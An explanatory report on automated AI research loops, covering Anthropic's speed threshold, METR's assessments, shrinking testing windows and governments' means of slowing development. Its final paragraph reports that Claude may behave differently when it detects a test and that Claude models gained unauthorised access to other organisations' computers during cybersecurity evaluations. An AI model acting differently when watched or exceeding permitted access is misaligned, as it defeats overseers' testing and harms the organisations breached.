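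Each of these levels can be reached with a ratio above or below one. By the formula for a loop below the threshold, a ratio of 0.5 is enough for Anthropic's doubling and 0.8 for OpenAI's fivefold speed. Even a superhuman research scientist might not sustain an acceleration if ideas got harder to find quickly enough. Conversely, a loop with a slow cycle could pass a ratio of one long before its speed doubled.

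Speed is still a sensible measure to use in a policy because people can estimate it at least roughly, and it determines how much time they have to check the AI's work. The ratio would be a better guide to what happens next, but nobody knows how to measure it, so a company can't base a commitment on it.

Anthropic's recent statements show that even a threshold for speed is hard to apply. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. Whether the threshold has been met also depends on whether the whole acceleration counts or only the part due to AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, its contribution is still below the threshold.

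On 2 November, Anthropic said in documents filed for its stock market listing that it might soon meet the threshold. Its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model probably did not meet it. A day later, a new filing said that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the documentation and the new filing can both be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about the models that Anthropic expects to build next. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, there is no evidence that Anthropic has built a system that improves itself autonomously.

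Acting on a forecast is better for safety than waiting for proof, since strong security takes time to build. But in the November filing Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications, so it isn't yet clear what the decision will change. The company's earlier assessments also give some reason for outside scrutiny. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. One criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI fully automated it, and METR's later study suggests that such a speedup did occur.

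### What a crossing would change for catastrophic risk

Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Whether a loop has passed the threshold affects that risk mainly by changing how much time people have to check each new model and what means they have to slow development.

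Suppose a company needs two months to test a model properly and releases one every six months. If the pace doubles and then stays there, a new model arrives every three months and there is still time to test it. If each interval is instead 20 percent shorter than the last, the intervals are 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1, 2.5 and then just under 2 months. After about 20 months, each new model arrives before the company has finished testing the previous one. The company could wait for the tests, but it would fall behind any competitor that didn't. By then, each model would be helping to build its successor before its own tests were finished, so a hidden flaw could spread before anybody found it.

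Governments also have more control over a loop below the threshold. It depends on growing supplies of chips, money and staff, so limiting that growth would eventually slow it. Above the threshold, the same limits might not be enough, because progress would keep accelerating on the chips the company already had. A government would have to restrict the research itself or take some of the chips. This is a strong reason to have rules and inspections in place before a loop crosses the threshold. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Rachel Steratore of the research organisation RAND says now is the time to prepare.

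Political resistance might prevent or delay a crossing. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Blocking data centres would have much less effect on a company that could keep improving its software on existing machines than on one whose progress still depended on more computing power.

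Many of the dangers don't depend on reaching a critical mass. If progress were merely fast, a company with a modest technical lead could gain a large advantage over its competitors, or even over governments. Cunningham and colleagues also worry that institutions such as courts and regulators would lag behind. Faster progress in only a few abilities could cause serious harm if one of them was hacking. Rodriguez reports that Mythos has already found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software.

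Human oversight can weaken even when the feedback loop is subcritical. Claude now helps evaluate new models and carry out safety audits at Anthropic, and the company has told investors that Claude may behave differently when it detects a test. Claude models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, all while Claude was still mainly an assistant in Anthropic's research.
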